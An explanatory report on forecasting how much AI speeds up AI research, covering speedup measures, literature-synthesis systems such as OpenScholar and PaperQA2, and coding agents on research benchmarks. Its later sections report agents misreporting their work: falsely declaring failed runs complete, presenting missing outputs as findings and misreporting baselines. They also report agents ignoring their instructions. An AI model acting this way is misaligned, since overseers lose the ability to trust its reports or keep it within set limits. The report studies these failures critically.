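# Forecasting how much faster AI research goes when AI reads the literature and writes the code

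## What is being forecast, and in what units

AI research and development is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. It includes inventing training methods, collecting data, writing software, running experiments and, on a broad definition, designing better chips. Until a few years ago, people did nearly all of this work with ordinary software tools. Today AI systems search and summarise scientific papers, write research code, and start and monitor experiments. A forecast of research acceleration is an estimate of how much faster AI improves because AI systems do part of this work.

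*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025, describes two views of AI's role in AI research. Some people see the early stages of a self-improvement loop, like the one behind the "intelligence explosion" that the computer scientist I. J. Good predicted in 1964. Others see new tools, comparable to the spreadsheet when it replaced paper accounts. Nobody can settle the disagreement without a unit of measurement. A claim that AI makes research "ten times faster" can refer to a single chore, a person's whole output or the yearly improvement of the models, and those numbers can differ greatly.

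### The work and what goes into it

Economists who study automation usually start by breaking a job into tasks. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) does this for frontier AI companies, the ones that build the most capable models, and sorts more than sixty tasks into six phases. OpenAI has since used the same list to classify what its researchers do with coding agents, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) glosses each phase in a few words:

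| Phase | What it covers | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | what to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | choosing whether to try a new training recipe at larger scale |
| Design | research ideas and engineering specifications | planning an experiment to test a hypothesis |
| Build | code and datasets | writing the program that carries out the experiment |
| Run | training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | spotting a training run that has gone wrong and rescuing it |
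| Analyse | experiments, models, deployment, outside work | interpreting an unexpected result |
| Communicate | findings, feedback, status, decisions | writing a memo on the main findings |

Literature synthesis means finding, reading and combining earlier papers into an answer or a review with citations. It falls mainly under Analyse, as the study of outside work, but it also informs choices in Decide and Design. For example, a researcher can drop an idea after learning that another group tried it and failed. A small earlier study that Toner and colleagues cite made "studying other work" a separate category.

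Coding belongs to the Build phase, but coding agents can also work outside it. These AI systems write, run and correct code over many steps without instructions for each one, and they can also launch a training run, monitor it and plot the results. Toner and colleagues also divide research more roughly by job. Research engineers write code, fix bugs and keep experiments from crashing, while research scientists form hypotheses, choose among ideas and allocate computing power. AI may speed up the engineers' tasks far more than the scientists', which is one reason a single speedup figure for "research" can mislead.

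Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does it end to end with little or no human involvement. A 2 means that AI speeds up parts of a task that a person still mostly drives. A 4 means that AI completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. The ratings describe who does the work, so a 4 doesn't show whether the task now takes half the time or a hundredth of it, or how much the task mattered to begin with. The task list helps forecasters notice when they are extrapolating only what is easy to measure. But it describes research as people do it now, and Epoch AI acknowledges that future AI systems might make progress in entirely different ways.

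All six phases draw on researchers' time, computing power and data. AI most directly saves researchers' time. Computing power, or compute, goes into both experiments and the large training runs that produce finished models, and a researcher who writes an experiment in an hour instead of a week still has to wait for it to run. In *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, the research organisation Forethought asked AI researchers about a future with advanced AI, and most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. Researchers make some of the data themselves. One employee of a frontier company told the Georgetown workshop about using internal AI tools to generate practice environments for training future models. AI can add to the supply of data in this way much sooner than it can add to the supply of chips.

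### Task speedup, researcher uplift and pace of progress

Task speedup is how many times faster a person does one task with AI, at equal quality. A literature search that takes four hours without AI and 24 minutes with it has a task speedup of 10. The number means little unless quality is held equal, because a person can also finish a search faster by leaving out half the papers.

Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises one researcher's total useful output, counting all of their work, including the thinking and meetings that AI may leave untouched. Kwa (2026), writing at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, distinguishes serial from parallel uplift. A serial uplift of 3 means that AI is as useful as having all researchers work three times as fast at everything, while a parallel uplift of 3 means that it is as useful as having three times as many researchers.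 The two figures can differ for the same tools because some research steps have to wait for earlier ones, so three people cannot always finish in a third of the time one person would take.

The pace of progress is how fast model capability improves per year, usually expressed as a multiple of the rate in an earlier period. In METR's (2025) forecasting exercise, a pace of 3 means that progress that took one year between 2018 and 2024 would take four months. METR measured the distance between two models in "effective compute", the factor by which developers would have had to scale up computing power to match the later model with the earlier model's algorithms, given about three months to adapt. If the later model used four times the compute, and better algorithms made each unit of compute three times as effective, effective compute grew twelvefold.

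A large task speedup can raise the pace of progress only slightly. Suppose a researcher spends four hours of a 40-hour week finding and reading papers, a time share of 10 per cent, and AI makes that work ten times faster. The week's work then takes 36.4 hours, and if the researcher fills the remaining time with more of the same mix, output rises by a factor of 1.10. Even an infinitely fast tool would raise it by a factor of only 1.11, because the other 36 hours of work would take as long as before. If every researcher at the company gets the same uplift, research as a whole speeds up by less than that, because it also depends on compute, which AI has not increased. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, under which an uplift of 1.10 speeds up research as a whole by about 5 per cent. If half of each year's gain in capability comes from larger training runs that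 the company would have paid for anyway, the pace of progress rises by less than 3 per cent.

Counts of activity are another kind of measure. OpenAI warns that research has many potential bottlenecks, which are tasks or inputs that limit total output once the others become faster or cheaper, so it expects the overall pace to lag behind its figures for code and experiments. Its follow-up that November, the second *Research acceleration* report (2026), lists changed lines of code and research experiments as "outputs" next to a capability index, a single score that combines many benchmarks so that people can compare models from different dates. Only the index bears directly on the pace of progress, since more code and experiments may or may not lead to progress.

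Two forecasters who both write "twice the pace" may be measuring different things. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, part of a well-known scenario of rapid AI development, uses an "AI R&D progress multiplier", which compares the speed of algorithmic progress with AI's help to the speed with humans alone, assuming no increase in training compute. Effective compute also counts increases in training compute. Kwa gives a hypothetical case in which the choice of measure matters. If a company's compute grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached about 3.5, its research would go roughly five times as fast as it had two years earlier, but AI would account for only a factor of 2.

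### Value against speed

For simplicity, the 40-hour week example above assumes that the researcher keeps doing the same mix of work. But when AI makes one kind of work faster, people tend to do more of it, and the time saved is then no longer a good measure of what they have gained.

METR (2026), in a note on task substitution, gives the example of a software engineer who works an eight-hour day. Before AI, the engineer writes four documents and four pull requests (packages of code changes for colleagues to review), each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends half the day on each, and so now produces four documents and eight pull requests. The productivity gain depends on which day's work is used to measure it. It is 33 per cent for the old day's work, which would now take six hours instead of eight, and 50 per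 cent for the new day's work, which would have taken twelve hours without AI.

Value uplift measures the increase in the value of what a person produces, rather than the time saved. Under METR's simplifying assumptions, it lies between the two time-based figures, at a point that depends on how easily one kind of work can substitute for the other. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, the formula METR uses for illustration, the engineer's value uplift is 41 per cent. The gap between the time-based figures widens quickly as the tool improves. If the time needed for a pull request falls from five hours to one, the same formula gives an uplift of 67 per cent on the old tasks, 200 per cent on the new tasks and 124 per cent in value. An engineer can therefore be right that the new tasks would have taken three times as long without the tool, even though the value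 of their output has only slightly more than doubled.

METR calls the extreme case a "Cadillac task", which is work that a person takes on only because AI has made it quick, and that adds much less value than the time saved would suggest. METR's (2026) report on a survey of technical workers gives the example of a researcher who has AI build an interactive dashboard for some data. The dashboard would have taken far longer to build by hand, but it was never very important to the project. For this reason, METR's (2026) analysis of coding-agent transcripts treats time savings on AI-assisted tasks as a soft upper bound on the true uplift.

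Measuring speed can also understate AI's value by missing cases where AI makes more valuable work possible. The ordering of the figures holds only if people spend their time where it does the most good, but they may misjudge how much AI helps, or use a new tool partly to learn it. The survey report still argues that value is closer than speed to what forecasters care about, a worker's contribution to AI progress, though it acknowledges that people find value harder to estimate. The researcher uplift that matters for the pace of progress is a gain in value, but much of the evidence is reported as gains in speed.

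### Level against growth rate

Research productivity is useful research output per researcher per unit of time. A forecast that AI will raise it once is very different from a forecast that AI will keep raising it. If researcher uplift goes from 1.5 to 2.0 in a year, productivity grows by 33 per cent that year, leaving aside growth from other causes. If uplift then stays at 2.0, researchers still produce twice what they would without AI, but AI adds no further growth. To add another 33 per cent each year, uplift would have to reach about 2.7 a year later and 3.6 the year after that. If it rose by only 0.5 each year, growth would slow to 25 per cent and then 20 per cent.

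This distinction is easy to lose because capability accumulates. Productivity is like a car's speed, and capability is like the distance it has covered. A car that goes from 50 to 100 kilometres an hour and stays there is no longer accelerating, but it covers twice as much ground every hour. Similarly, a single rise in productivity can keep progress faster than before for a long time. How long depends on diminishing returns to research, the tendency of each further improvement to need more effort than the last. A high but constant uplift would not be enough for an intelligence explosion, which would require the uplift to keep rising because each generation of models helps to build a better one.

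### Who needs the number, and how people arrive at it

Some companies have tied safety decisions to the pace of progress. In April 2026, Anthropic assessed one of its models against a threshold of a "sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of its overall pace of progress. Because this threshold is for pace, reaching it would take a researcher uplift of about 3.5 under Greenblatt's rule. METR later studied non-public company data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

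Timelines also depend on the forecast speedup. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the forecasters behind AI 2027 put full automation of coding three to five years later than their previous model had, in significant part because they now assumed smaller speedups before that point. The speedup matters to governments and the public for planning because, as Toner and colleagues point out, faster progress leaves less time to notice what new systems can do and to step in.

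Estimates usually start from the time AI saves on single tasks, such as reading the literature and writing research code. Controlled experiments measure these savings by timing people with and without AI, while surveys, code counts and usage records from the labs provide evidence from daily work. To estimate researcher uplift, forecasters weight each task's speedup by its share of working time and adjust for a shift towards less valuable work. They then account for compute, data and diminishing returns to estimate the pace of progress. They can also estimate that pace directly by tracking a capability index over time and looking for a change in its growth rate, and they can examine how much earlier tools in software and science raised total output after speeding up single tasks.

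## How automated literature synthesis works and how much time it saves

A language model can write a fluent literature review from memory, but many of the papers it cites may not exist. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He et al., 2024) reports that when GPT-4o answered research questions without a search engine, 79 per cent of the papers it cited in computer science and 95 per cent of those in biomedicine were made up. Developers of literature tools therefore use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search engine first fetches passages from real papers and the model then writes its answer from those passages.

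Asai and colleagues' system, OpenScholar, is a convenient example because its developers released the code, the models and the index of papers. It comes from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) announced *Nature*'s acceptance of the work in February 2026, but the figures below come from the 2024 preprint.

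### From a question to a cited answer

Before the system could take questions, its developers cut 45 million open-access papers into more than 230 million passages of 250 words each. A small model then turned each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages on similar subjects get similar numbers, so the system can match a question to a relevant passage even if the two share few words.

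OpenScholar searches for passages in three ways. It turns the question into an embedding and takes the 100 passages closest to it. It also has the language model write keywords for Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine that handles long questions poorly, and takes the ten most-cited papers for each keyword. Finally, it sends the original question to a web search engine restricted to academic sites. Together these searches return 100 to 1,000 passages, and models write worse answers when given too many irrelevant ones.

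A second model then ranks the shortlist by taking the question and one passage together and scoring the passage's relevance. This is more precise than comparing embeddings computed separately, but it would be far too slow for all 230 million passages. OpenScholar keeps at most three passages from any one paper, gives some weight to citation counts, and passes the top ten passages to the language model if the question calls for several papers.

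The model writes a draft with citations and then up to three comments on it, for example that the answer covers results from only one type of task. If material is missing, the model writes a new query, the search runs again, and the model revises the draft. Finally, it checks whether the retrieved passages support each statement that needs a source and adds any missing citations.

Asai and colleagues removed these steps one at a time to see how much each contributed. With GPT-4o as the writer, dropping the ranking step lowered the correctness score on computer science questions from 57.7 to 52.4 out of 100, and the citation score from 39.5 to 22.9. Dropping either the self-criticism or the final citation check lowered correctness by two to three points and the citation score by about nine. Choosing what the model reads therefore mattered more than having it revise its answer. The full process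 cost about five cents a question.

OpenScholar follows its steps in a mostly fixed order. PaperQA2, described two months earlier in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024), lets the model choose the next step. It can search again with different keywords if the first search found little, or follow a useful paper's citations in both directions. When the developers made PaperQA2 follow a fixed sequence, its accuracy fell significantly. The "deep research" agents that AI companies now sell also search over many rounds, as does DR Tulu, one of OpenScholar's successors at Ai2.

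### Accuracy against experts

To compare PaperQA2 with people, Skarlinski and colleagues wrote 248 multiple-choice questions about obscure findings in recent biology papers. Each answer appeared in the body of a paper but not in its abstract. The people had, or were working towards, a doctorate in biology or a related science. They had about a week, could use any online tools, and were paid $3 to $12 per question as an incentive to answer correctly. They answered 67.7 per cent of the questions correctly and PaperQA2 answered 66.0 per cent, a difference well within the noise. But PaperQA2 declined to answer about a fifth of the questions. On the questions each side did answer, PaperQA2 was right 85.2 per cent of the time and the people 73.8 per cent. This second comparison may matter more to a researcher who has to decide which answers to double-check.

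Real research questions are rarely multiple-choice. Asai and colleagues had doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers write 108 literature questions in computer science, physics and biomedicine and answer them without AI, which took an average of 56 minutes per question. Other experts then compared these answers with OpenScholar's. They preferred OpenScholar with GPT-4o 70 per cent of the time and the human answer 23 per cent of the time, and the rest were ties. They preferred GPT-4o without the search system only 32 per cent of the time. The experts mostly praised OpenScholar's wider coverage, but complained that it sometimes cited dated or minor papers instead of the standard ones.

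OpenScholar's answers were also 2.4 times as long as the human ones, and length can sway a judge. But when the developers cut the answers to roughly human length in a follow-up with 50 questions, experts still rated 75 per cent of them at least as good as the human answers, so length doesn't explain the result. A bigger concern is that the experts spent about five minutes on each comparison, which is enough to judge whether an answer looks complete and sensible but hardly enough to open the cited papers.

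The citations need checking even when the papers are real, because a paper may not support the sentence that cites it. OpenScholar's own small model cited no invented papers in the test where GPT-4o invented most of its references. But OpenScholar's citation score on computer science questions was only 40 to 48 out of 100. The score combines the share of statements that have adequate support with the share of citations that provide it. Asai and colleagues consider this measure too strict, because a citation often also supports the uncited sentence next to it.

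Two medical studies of ChatGPT-5 seem to disagree about how far newer products have fixed the problem. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a cardiology study, found no invented references in lists of up to ten papers. When the researchers asked for longer lists, 17 per cent of ChatGPT-5's references were invented, all of them after the eleventh entry and nearly all in one broad, emerging topic. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, which used orthopaedic guidelines, found only 49 per cent of citations fully correct. The results differ partly because the orthopaedic study counted any mismatch with the official database record as an error, even a typing mistake, while the cardiology study set aside slips that a reader could easily correct. However, the orthopaedic study describes its figure as an upper limit on reliability, because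 it didn't check whether the cited papers were relevant.

Missing papers are harder to notice than wrong ones, and benchmarks from 2026 suggest that agents still miss a lot. *SciExplore* (2026) includes a task that requires agents to assemble structured information from many sources. Google's and OpenAI's deep research products each recovered only about 30 per cent of the entries they should have found, compared with 17 per cent for an ordinary model with a search tool.

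*Inspire* (2026) tests something closer to what an AI researcher needs. It gives the agent a description of the problem that each of 476 computer science papers solved, with the solution removed. The agent must find the earlier work that the solution drew on, searching only literature from at least three months before the paper appeared. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most useful papers are near the top of a list of ten. The best agent scored 0.284. Agents were better at finding one relevant predecessor than at finding all of them.

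These scores are probably somewhat too harsh, because *Inspire* and many similar tests treat a paper's own reference list as the answer key. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) notes that authors also cite papers for reasons other than their topic, such as to credit software. Omitting such a paper isn't necessarily a failure, and an agent gets no credit for finding a relevant paper that the authors overlooked. The same study found that a deep research pipeline, which reads a full paper and follows citations outward from it, recovered about ten times as many references as a plain database search. An agent can therefore find far more than an ordinary search does and still miss much of what a careful specialist would want.

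### Time saved and time spent checking

To estimate the task speedup, we can start from Asai and colleagues' figure of 56 minutes per answer. If the system takes one minute and the researcher spends five reading the result, the speedup is about 9. If the researcher also opens ten of the cited papers and spends three minutes on each, the total rises to 36 minutes and the speedup drops to about 1.6. The speedup therefore depends mainly on how much checking the answer needs. A researcher who wants a first impression of an unfamiliar topic can skip most of the checking, but one who is about to commit a month of work to a published result needs to do it.

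The savings look largest for systematic reviews, common in medicine, in which a team screens every study that might bear on a question and extracts the data under fixed rules. In 2025 Christian Cao and colleagues reported that their system, otto-SR, had reproduced and updated twelve reviews from the Cochrane medical library in two days, work they estimated at about twelve person-years. That implies a speedup of more than a thousand times, but AI researchers seldom do systematic reviews. In screening, otto-SR caught 96.7 per cent of the eligible studies, compared with 81.7 per cent for pairs of human reviewers. More recently, *A two-stage RAG-LLM pipeline for roadmapping neuroscience research in operational environments* summarised several other comparisons, reporting that language models come close to human accuracy at structured extraction but still invent content and struggle with tasks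 that need deep knowledge of the field.

To turn any such speedup into researcher uplift, a forecaster needs to know what share of their time researchers spend reading, and the evidence on that is old. Carol Tenopir and colleagues have surveyed American academics about their reading for decades. In 2012 respondents reported reading about 22 articles a month, at roughly half an hour each. That is about two and a half hours a week, or 6 per cent of a 40-hour week, so even instant reading would raise total output by less than 7 per cent. The figure leaves out time spent searching, and AI researchers may well read more because their field moves so fast. A hard question can also take far longer than an ordinary article. *Beyond text*, a paper on biomedical search, cites an estimate of up to four hours of expert time for one complex medical query.

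Recent surveys cover AI use as a whole. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed more than 600 scientists. They reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average and putting most of that time back into research. The saving includes time spent on coding, data analysis and writing as well as literature work. Hall writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the respondents came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

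Codreanu told Hall that 89 per cent of the scientists who save time spend more than a tenth of the saving on checking AI output, and 46 per cent spend more than a quarter. If the seven hours saved don't already account for checking, a scientist who spends a quarter of them on it keeps a little over five. But the time spent checking doesn't show how many errors get through, and someone who accepts a wrong citation without looking will report a larger saving than someone who catches it.

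*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, analysed over half a million research messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academics. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a summary of the study by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, gives the split as 28 per cent for reading and learning and 27 per cent for writing and communication. We can't infer much about how scientists' time was divided from these shares, because one message might replace an afternoon of searching while another might fix a sentence. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of their requests.

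In a survey of 251 of the participants, respondents estimated that AI made them about 1.9 times as productive at equal quality, with the largest gain in writing research software (2.83 times) and the smallest in research administration (1.35 times). The most common difficulty, named by about 45 per cent, was the time needed to check and correct output.

The 1.9 figure is hard to reconcile with the Google survey. If AI lets a scientist fit 47 hours' worth of old work into a 40-hour week, productivity has risen by a factor of about 1.18. OpenAI's respondents had chosen to join a ChatGPT programme, which may explain part of the difference, and some may have been thinking mainly of the tasks where AI helps them most. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), an account of the OpenAI study's reception, quotes Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, who doubts the reported gains because people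 judge their own productivity badly and AI enthusiasts judge it worse. The Google figure is also self-reported. A forecaster could not safely use either survey's figure alone as the speedup for literature work.

### Results that nobody on the team knew about

These comparisons of time miss what happens when a search turns up something that the researchers would otherwise never have found.

In October 2025, researchers used GPT-5 to search the literature on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems that a website tracking them listed as open. An OpenAI executive at first presented these as new solutions. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website, objected that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The result was therefore less impressive as mathematics, but it is still a strong example of literature search,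 because GPT-5 found solutions that a specialist who kept track of these problems had missed.

OpenAI's *Early experiments in accelerating science with GPT‑5* (2025) describes the same ability more generally. Researchers who worked with GPT-5 reported that it found references and connections they hadn't known about, including some in other languages and in hard-to-access sources. OpenAI calls this conceptual search because the model looks for related ideas without relying on shared keywords. The company chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens. It also warns that GPT-5 can invent plausible citations.

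A few finds could matter more than many faster searches. Suppose that AI cuts a check for earlier work from an hour to ten minutes, and that one check in fifty reveals that a two-week project has already been done, which a manual search would have missed. Each check then saves 50 minutes of searching and avoids an average of 1.6 hours of duplicated work, nearly twice as much. A study that only timed literature searches would miss the second saving, which counts as value uplift. The one-in-fifty rate is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real one, which could easily be ten times higher in one field than in another.

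AI also makes it possible to do literature work that people rarely attempted before. Skarlinski and colleagues had PaperQA2 compare the claims in 93 randomly chosen biology papers with other literature. It flagged an average of 2.3 contradictions per paper, and human experts agreed with 70 per cent of those they reviewed. Few scientists would do this by hand for even one paper, so, as with METR's Cadillac tasks, counting the hours saved would overstate the value of the work.

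An agent needs to find only one earlier attempt to save a team from repeating it, and in *Inspire*, agents found single predecessors more easily than full sets. But a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that nobody has tried the idea. OpenScholar ranks papers partly by citation count, which may push an obscure paper the team has never heard of down the results.

### How far the findings carry over to AI research

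Much of this evidence comes from biology and medicine, and AI research differs from them in ways that pull in both directions.

Most AI researchers post their papers online for free, while many medical papers are behind paywalls. Asai and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to fields where papers are harder to obtain. Claims in AI papers can also be easier to check. Hall contrasts a mathematical proof, which people can check against formal rules, with a prediction about a protein, which somebody has to test in a laboratory. Many claims in AI papers fall between the two. A researcher can rerun a small experiment in an afternoon if the code is public, but may only be able to check a claim about a training run that cost millions of dollars by reading the paper more carefully.

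However, much of the information that would be useful to a frontier AI company is unpublished. Companies keep many of their best methods secret, and researchers everywhere tend not to write up failed experiments. A tool that searches only published papers can't show a team that a competitor tried the same idea last year and failed. It could find failed attempts within the team's own company if it had access to internal reports and experiment logs. None of the evaluations above tested that kind of search, although it may be where a large company could avoid the most duplicated work.

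Faster reading also doesn't speed up the rest of the research process. In the Google survey, 44 per cent of scientists said that their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41 per cent said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI tools across the research process, describes a similar imbalance, in which AI produces ideas, text and code faster than anyone can verify them. AI researchers don't have to wait for cell cultures to grow, but somebody still has to turn an idea from a paper into working code and find the computing power to test it.

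## How agents turn papers into working code, and where they fail

A paper on training small language models might propose a new rule for adjusting the learning rate, the setting that controls how much each training step changes the model, and report that the rule cuts the number of steps needed to reach a target score by 15 per cent. A team that wants to know whether the rule would help its own models has to turn the text into code and run it. This can take a researcher anywhere from an afternoon to several weeks, and teams now give this kind of work to coding agents.

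### From the text to a result

The agent first has to extract the method from prose, equations and diagrams. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* gives some idea of how hard this is. Its 19 tasks come from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model fastest. In each task, the agent starts from one record-holder's code and tries to reproduce the improvement that set the next record. Without hints, agents built on models from early 2025 recovered no more than a fifth of the human speedup. Pseudocode, an outline of the algorithm in near-English, helped them more than a prose description or text written like a paper. Those models are long out of date, but the result suggests that much of the difficulty was working out from the text what the code should do.

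Then the agent has to fill in what the paper leaves out. Our imaginary paper may describe the rule carefully but omit how to set the model's starting weights or which documents to remove from the training data. An agent can guess most of these details from common practice, but one wrong guess can wipe out a 15 per cent gain. If the code is public, the agent can look the details up.

Agents used to fail often when writing code and getting it to run, with problems ranging from missing software packages to crashed machines. They now handle most of these problems alone. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing. The agent found the cause and fixed it.

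Comparing the result with the paper is harder. If the agent measures a gain of 4 per cent instead of 15, the rule may be worse than its inventors thought, or the code may contain a mistake that produces no error message. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that Epoch AI had GPT-6 Astra carry out. The model set the limit on output length so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing. Agents do catch some of these errors. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' runs, a replication seemed to overturn the main result until the agent rechecked the statistics and found a mistake.

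Debugging means repeating this loop until the numbers match or the agent has good reason to think the paper is wrong. Agents often stop too early. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study of ten models running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Of 849 failed runs, 641 ended with a message saying the work was complete, so researchers have to check the work itself.

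### Tests of research engineering

Four benchmarks from 2024 and 2025 test different parts of this process. Their early scores are now mainly of historical interest.

| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | Size | Early results |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench | get a published study's code and data to run, then answer questions about the output | 270 tasks from 90 papers | 21% on the hardest level |
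| ResearchCodeBench | fill in missing pieces of a recent paper's code | 212 pieces from 20 papers | 37% for the best model |
| PaperBench | rebuild a machine-learning paper's experiments without the authors' code | 20 papers, 8,316 graded requirements | 21% for the best agent |
| RE-Bench | improve the score on a research-engineering problem | 7 problems, 71 attempts by 61 experts | agents ahead at 2 hours, people ahead with more time |

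CORE-Bench skips the first steps because the code already exists, and it was the first of these benchmarks that agents solved. By the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 running in Claude Code scored 78 per cent on the hardest level. The benchmark's developers raised the score to 95 per cent after checking the answers by hand, because the automatic grader had marked correct answers wrong.

PaperBench tests the whole process of turning a paper's text into results. The papers' original authors helped write the grading scheme and clarify missing details, so that gaps in the papers would not decide the outcome. Agents earned most of their points for writing plausible code and few for running it and matching the published numbers. On a subset of the papers, the best agent scored 27 per cent and a human baseline 41 per cent, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*.

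In RE-Bench, METR gave agents and human experts the same problems under the same conditions. The agents did better with a two-hour limit, but the people gained more from extra time. An agent can try many small changes in two hours, while a person is still reading the code. With more time, the person benefits more from understanding why the first attempts failed.

Newer agents can keep working for much longer, at least when progress is easy to check. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes agents completing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that METR built with Epoch AI, an agent has to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. It can compare its version with the original as often as needed to find what remains to be fixed.

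The NanoGPT speedrun gives similarly clear feedback, because each change is judged by whether it shortens the training run. By METR's (2026) count, the public competition had cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes by March 2026. METR now tests new models on a constrained version, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", mainly because of its strong speedrun performance and information that Anthropic supplied. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of these findings before METR approved it.

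Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* tests AI models on the related task of improving the optimiser, the part of the program that updates a model during training. The company ran 18 models a total of 153 times without human help, using eight high-end chips per run for up to about eight days. Claude Fable 5 closed 81.7 per cent of the gap to the human record, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 53.6 per cent and the Chinese model Kimi K3 with 52.2 per cent. Each figure is the model's best result from, on average, eight or nine runs, so a typical run did worse. Prime Intellect also doubts that methods from such a contest would necessarily work at larger scale or be useful in real training.

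METR's capability update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was meant to cover work that is harder to score. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that this length had been doubling every four months. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities continued to grow exponentially.

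Models did worse on the tasks that required judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. This is simple when a program can check the answer and much harder when nobody will know for months whether a research direction was good.

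### Engineering against the whole research project

An agent that could implement any published method would still have to choose which method to try and recognise when a result was worth having. Kirgis and colleagues, of the CRUX research project, tested these abilities in what they call shadow evaluations. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that human teams had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when the inputs to a model for tabular data no longer resemble its training data. Neither paper was public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers.

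An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 of credit for calling AI models, a separate budget for computing power and full web access. Some of the original authors then graded its two papers as they would for a top conference. They gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete, typeset papers. People had to step in for only one technical fault, a bug in the software that ran the agents. Before the experiment, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve. The literature reviews impressed the graders, although the final papers cited far fewer sources than the human ones (36 against 69, and 16 against 52). The graders also noted that the agents'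 first hypotheses resembled the graders' own.

Kirgis and colleagues traced the rejections to five recurring failures:

- The agents had poor judgement about what makes research publishable. They rejected promising hypotheses after testing them on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, and then presented these weak negative results as findings.
- They responded unimaginatively to criticism of the research design. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in some fifteen rounds of revision, and they mostly answered it by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.
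- They didn't back out of dead ends. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five.
- They managed their resources badly. Each spent less than half of its credit for AI models and finished with hours to spare, even though its paper fell short of its own standard.
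- They drifted away from their instructions. They ignored rules about exploration time and outside reviews, and both papers ran over the nine-page limit, which alone would have led NeurIPS to reject them.

The second failure is puzzling because the AI reviews had raised many of the problems that later troubled the human graders. But the reviews listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. If an AI reviewer could reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use its verdicts to train better research agents. Because both papers were bad, we can't tell whether this reviewer has that ability or rejects everything.

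The sample is small. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Opus 4.8 is also no longer among the strongest models. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and saw nearly all the same failures. A fault in the original software therefore probably doesn't explain them, but we can't tell from this how models from the end of 2026 would do.

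The more recent *Into the Unknown* (2026) tested nine agents on 15 open research problems. Of the 135 submissions, 120 failed to meet some requirement for the method, 104 had inadequate analysis or explanation, and 83 missed the targets a scientist had set. GPT-6 Astra passed every research-integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while six of the nine agents had no paper that passed them all. Fifteen submissions misreported baseline results, most of them from agents built on open-weight models, which anyone can download. By contrast, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that their agents had hidden or misrepresented data. Evaluators therefore can't assume that because one agent reports honestly, another will.

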